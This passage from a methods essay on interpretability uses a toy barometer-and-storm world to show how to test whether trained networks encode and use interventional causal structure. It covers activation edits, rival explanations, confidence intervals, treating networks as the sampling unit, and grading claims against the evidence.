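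6. **Edit the activations.** In a log with the pressure forced to normal, change the represented pressure to low. Copy the whole state from a forced-low log first, then try the smaller edit. Fit the smaller edit to the pressure alone, never to the storm forecast. Also change the represented rate of false low readings from 0.1 to 0.5, which should lower the forecast after a low reading from 0.66 to 0.40.
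7. **Compare the graphs.** Build one graph from the edits and another from the forced actions, and compare both with the true graph. Repeat this for the networks from the twin world, where the arrow between front and pressure should point the other way.

Step 6 also uses the whole-state copy as the standard for judging the size of the smaller edit's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training can inflate this effect.

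### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the result each explanation predicts. A "shared" network encodes the structure and uses one represented pressure for all its forecasts. A "parallel" network also gives correct forecasts but computes them separately from its represented pressure. The state tracker keeps its current values correct after a forcing but leaves its storm forecast unchanged.

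| Test | Shared | Parallel | State tracker | Local rules | Observational model | History table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure readout on new logs | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Storm forecast, needle A forced low and needle B seen high | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | Erratic |
| Storm forecast, pressure forced low | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 | Erratic | 0.80 | Erratic |
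| Represented front, pressure forced low | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Erratic | 0.75 | None |
| Storm forecast, needle A seen low, false-low rate 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.40 | Erratic |
| Storm forecast, represented pressure edited from normal to low | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.31 | Erratic | 0.80 | Nothing to edit |
| Arrow between front and pressure in the twin worlds | Reverses | Reverses, using forced actions | Missing or unclear | Unclear | Same in both | None |

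A network could learn the local rule in the second row from training days with a forced needle and no other evidence, when the correct forecast is always 0.31. The observational model also gives 0.31, because it treats the two readings as conflicting evidence. This test therefore can't distinguish the local rule from the observational model, but it does distinguish both from the correct networks.

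Four of the tests together separate all six explanations:

- **The readout on new logs** separates the history table from everything else.
- **Forcing the pressure** separates the observational model, the state tracker and the two correct networks from one another.
- **The shifted false-low rate** separates local rules from the observational model, and both from the remaining networks.
- **The pressure edit** separates the shared network from the parallel one.

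The other tests reduce the chance that a network passes by luck. The experimenter should report results separately for each kind of log, because an average could hide a mixture of these explanations.

### Knowing the structure without a shared variable

The parallel network satisfies the target claim for actions because its forecasts and represented values respond correctly when an action is given through the ordinary input. It fails only when the experimenter edits the represented pressure. Copying the whole state changes both branches and gives the correct 0.60.

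A small edit could also fail because it used the wrong direction. To check, the experimenter can copy the branches one at a time from a forced-low log. If copying the pressure branch changes nothing and copying the storm branch gives 0.60, the parallel explanation is better.

Branches may also interact. Suppose two branches each give a storm forecast of 0.10, and the network outputs the lower forecast. Raising one branch to 0.60 leaves the output at 0.10, but raising both increases it to 0.60. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measure of a component's effect in activation patching includes such interactions. Changing the measure or the choice of components doesn't reliably remove them, so the paper recommends using them as a diagnostic. In this design, a large difference between joint and separate edits would indicate that the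 network has more than one route from pressure to storms.

### How much a success rate shows

Suppose the pressure edit succeeds in 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen logs in one network. The exact 95% binomial interval for the success rate is 88.0% to 91.8%, assuming that the experimenter chose the number of edits beforehand and that the edits are independent.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives intervals for less tidy procedures. An experimenter who checks the result after every edit, and stops when it looks good, needs an interval that holds at every possible stopping point. The simplest version has a half-width of

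√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 9.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 80.5% to 99.5%. Intervals that adapt to the variance of the results are narrower. In Asiaee's experiment on a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, establishing a mean recovery of at least 90% took 102 runs with the adaptive interval and 1,875 with the simple one.

Searching for the best edit also widens the interval. If the experimenter tried 20 sites and reported the best, dividing the permitted error probability by 20 increases the margin of error from about 1.9 points to 2.9.

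A success rate also depends on which edits the experimenter samples. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, while swapping some unit values between images. The two networks agreed in 99% of cases when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. For the barometer, anyone who reports success on "90% of edits" should specify the logs, the size of the changes and the false-low rates.

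More edits reduce estimation error, but not the three other problems that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes from it: every explanation under consideration fits badly, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, or the experiment measures something other than what the claim is about. A million pressure edits would give a very precise success rate, but they wouldn't show what happens when someone forces a needle.

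### Why networks are the unit

A claim about a training method concerns networks that the method would produce in the future, so the sample size is the number of separately trained networks. Suppose five networks succeed on 98%, 97%, 95%, 92% and 68% of 1,000 edits each. Their mean is 90%. Treating the results as 5,000 independent edits gives a margin of 0.8 points. Treating the five networks as the sample gives a standard deviation of 12.5 points and a margin of

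2.78 × 12.5 / √5 = 15.5 points

The second margin is only approximate with so few networks, but it accounts for the chance that the next network will resemble the fifth. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the mistake in the first calculation as having "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It recommends at least 10 random starts and calls 30 comfortable.

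The same arithmetic applies to the share of networks that pass a fixed test. If 10 out of 10 networks pass, the exact 95% interval for that share begins at 69%, and if 30 out of 30 pass, it begins at 88%. Two of Liu and Chen's three networks passed their velocity-edit test, which gives an interval from 9% to 99%. Their result shows that such edits can work, but it provides little evidence about how often the training method produces a network in which they do.

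If the test logs are also a limited sample, the experimenter can resample both networks and logs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which does this for language models trained from several random starts. The experimenter can't learn from different starts alone what would happen with other training data. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises restricting the claim to the training set used unless the experimenter has varied that too.

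### Tests that share a readout

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. If results are independent under both explanations, you can multiply their ratios. Tests that use the same readout usually aren't independent, because a fault in the readout affects all of them.

Suppose two tests check that the represented pressure stays the same after someone forces needle A or needle B. A network that encodes the structure passes each with probability 0.9. An observational model passes each by luck with probability 0.05, unless the readout is faulty. There is a 10% chance of a fault that makes it pass both, for example because the readout has learned to respond to the "forced" token. For the observational model,

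P(passes one test) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

P(passes both tests) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.102

One pass gives a ratio of 0.9/0.145 = 6.2. Multiplying 6.2 by itself gives about 38 for two passes, but the correct ratio is 0.81/0.102 = 7.9. Starting from odds of 10 to 1 against the target claim, the mistaken calculation makes them almost 4 to 1 in favour, while the correct one leaves them slightly against. The ratio never exceeds 10, however many tests of this kind the network passes.

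A test of the storm forecast uses the network's output, so it needs no readout. If its result is independent of the others, and the network would pass with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, the test contributes a ratio of 18. The combined ratio is then 7.9 × 18 = 142, and the odds become about 14 to 1 in favour. One test with a different possible fault adds far more evidence than another test with the same readout. Tests can also share an edit, a set of logs or a network.

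These ratios compare the target claim only with the observational model, so each other rival needs its own calculation. A correct forecast after someone forces the pressure is strong evidence against an observational model, but it is about equally likely under the shared and parallel networks, giving a ratio of about 1 between them.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three levels to claims about language models' internals. A successful readout is evidence of association, so it supports "pressure is decodable from this layer". An edit is evidence about an intervention, so it supports "changing this layer changes the forecast under the tested conditions". It doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism. It also doesn't show what would have happened in a particular run under a different edit, because that claim is counterfactual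 and needs further assumptions about what stays fixed.

Another test is whether the evidence identifies the quantity in the claim, meaning that it rules out other values. Identifiability results in causal representation learning show which hidden variables a method can recover, under which assumptions, and what remains ambiguous. For example, one method uses pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts. It recovers each concept, apart from its order and scale, provided the concepts vary enough. It can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

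In the barometer world, needle A and the alarm always match unless somebody interferes with the alarm. No method could determine from ordinary logs whether a direction in the activations represents the needle or the alarm, so the experimenter would have to add logs in which someone silences the alarm. Joshi and colleagues also state that a variable's identifiability doesn't establish that a model computes with it, and that establishing this requires interventions.

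A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers compared the level of the method behind each claim with the level the claim's wording implies. About 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

The percentages depend heavily on how one reads a few common verbs. Language models assigned the levels, and their agreement on the wording of claims was 0.56, below the preset threshold of 0.6. When the model behind the main figures repeated the task with a fixed prompt, its rate fell to 41.9%. The study's codebook classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while its checklist for researchers classifies it as a claim about association. The study is better evidence that these verbs lack a settled meaning than that half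 the claims are exaggerated.

Neel Nanda and others argue that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how well they do on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would work for that task but fail elsewhere. In the barometer example, a good storm forecast is enough if nobody will ever touch the needles, but it isn't enough for deciding what to do with them.

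For claims about an environment, their three levels need one addition, a comparison with the simulator. The stronger claims below require it because edits provide evidence about what Mohammadpour and Franke call "within-model causality", but not about "behind-data causality".

### Graded claims

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "Pressure is readable from layer 6." | A simple readout works on new logs and beats the raw-input, untrained-network and random-label baselines. |
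| "Changing this direction in layer 6 changes the storm forecast." | The edit has a larger effect than random and wrong-target edits on new logs. |
| "The network uses its represented pressure to forecast storms." | In addition to the evidence for both claims above, the edit is fitted only to pressure, its effect is consistent with a whole-state copy, and controls exclude a dormant pathway. |
| "The network predicts the effects of these actions." | Its forecasts match the simulator for held-out actions, including outcomes that should not change. |
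| "The network distinguishes forcing the pressure from seeing it." | It passes where a hidden common cause makes the answers differ, and networks from the twin world give the other answer. |
| "The network encodes these interventional facts over this range." | In addition to the evidence for the two claims above, its represented causes and effects respond correctly, and it passes shifts that defeat local rules. |
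| "The network encodes and uses these interventional facts over this range." | In addition, edits to the represented variables spread as the simulator predicts, in both directions of the asymmetry test. |

The claims can't be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest. The parallel network supports "encodes these interventional facts" but not "uses its represented pressure", and the reverse is true of the storm forecaster with one hidden pressure unit. Vakalis's running-animal networks support only "readable" for speed, because their predictions of effects were less accurate than predicting no change. The accurate answers that Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network gave about held-out causal models are good evidence for "predicts the effects", and their edit of a single causal link is a first step towards showing "uses".

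A claim about the training method needs the same evidence from many networks. If 27 of the 30 barometer networks passed every test, the experimenter could write: "Of 30 networks trained on these logs, 27 encoded and used the effects on storms of forcing the pressure and needle A, for false-low rates from 0.1 to 0.9." The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of networks trained this way that would pass would be 73% to 98%.
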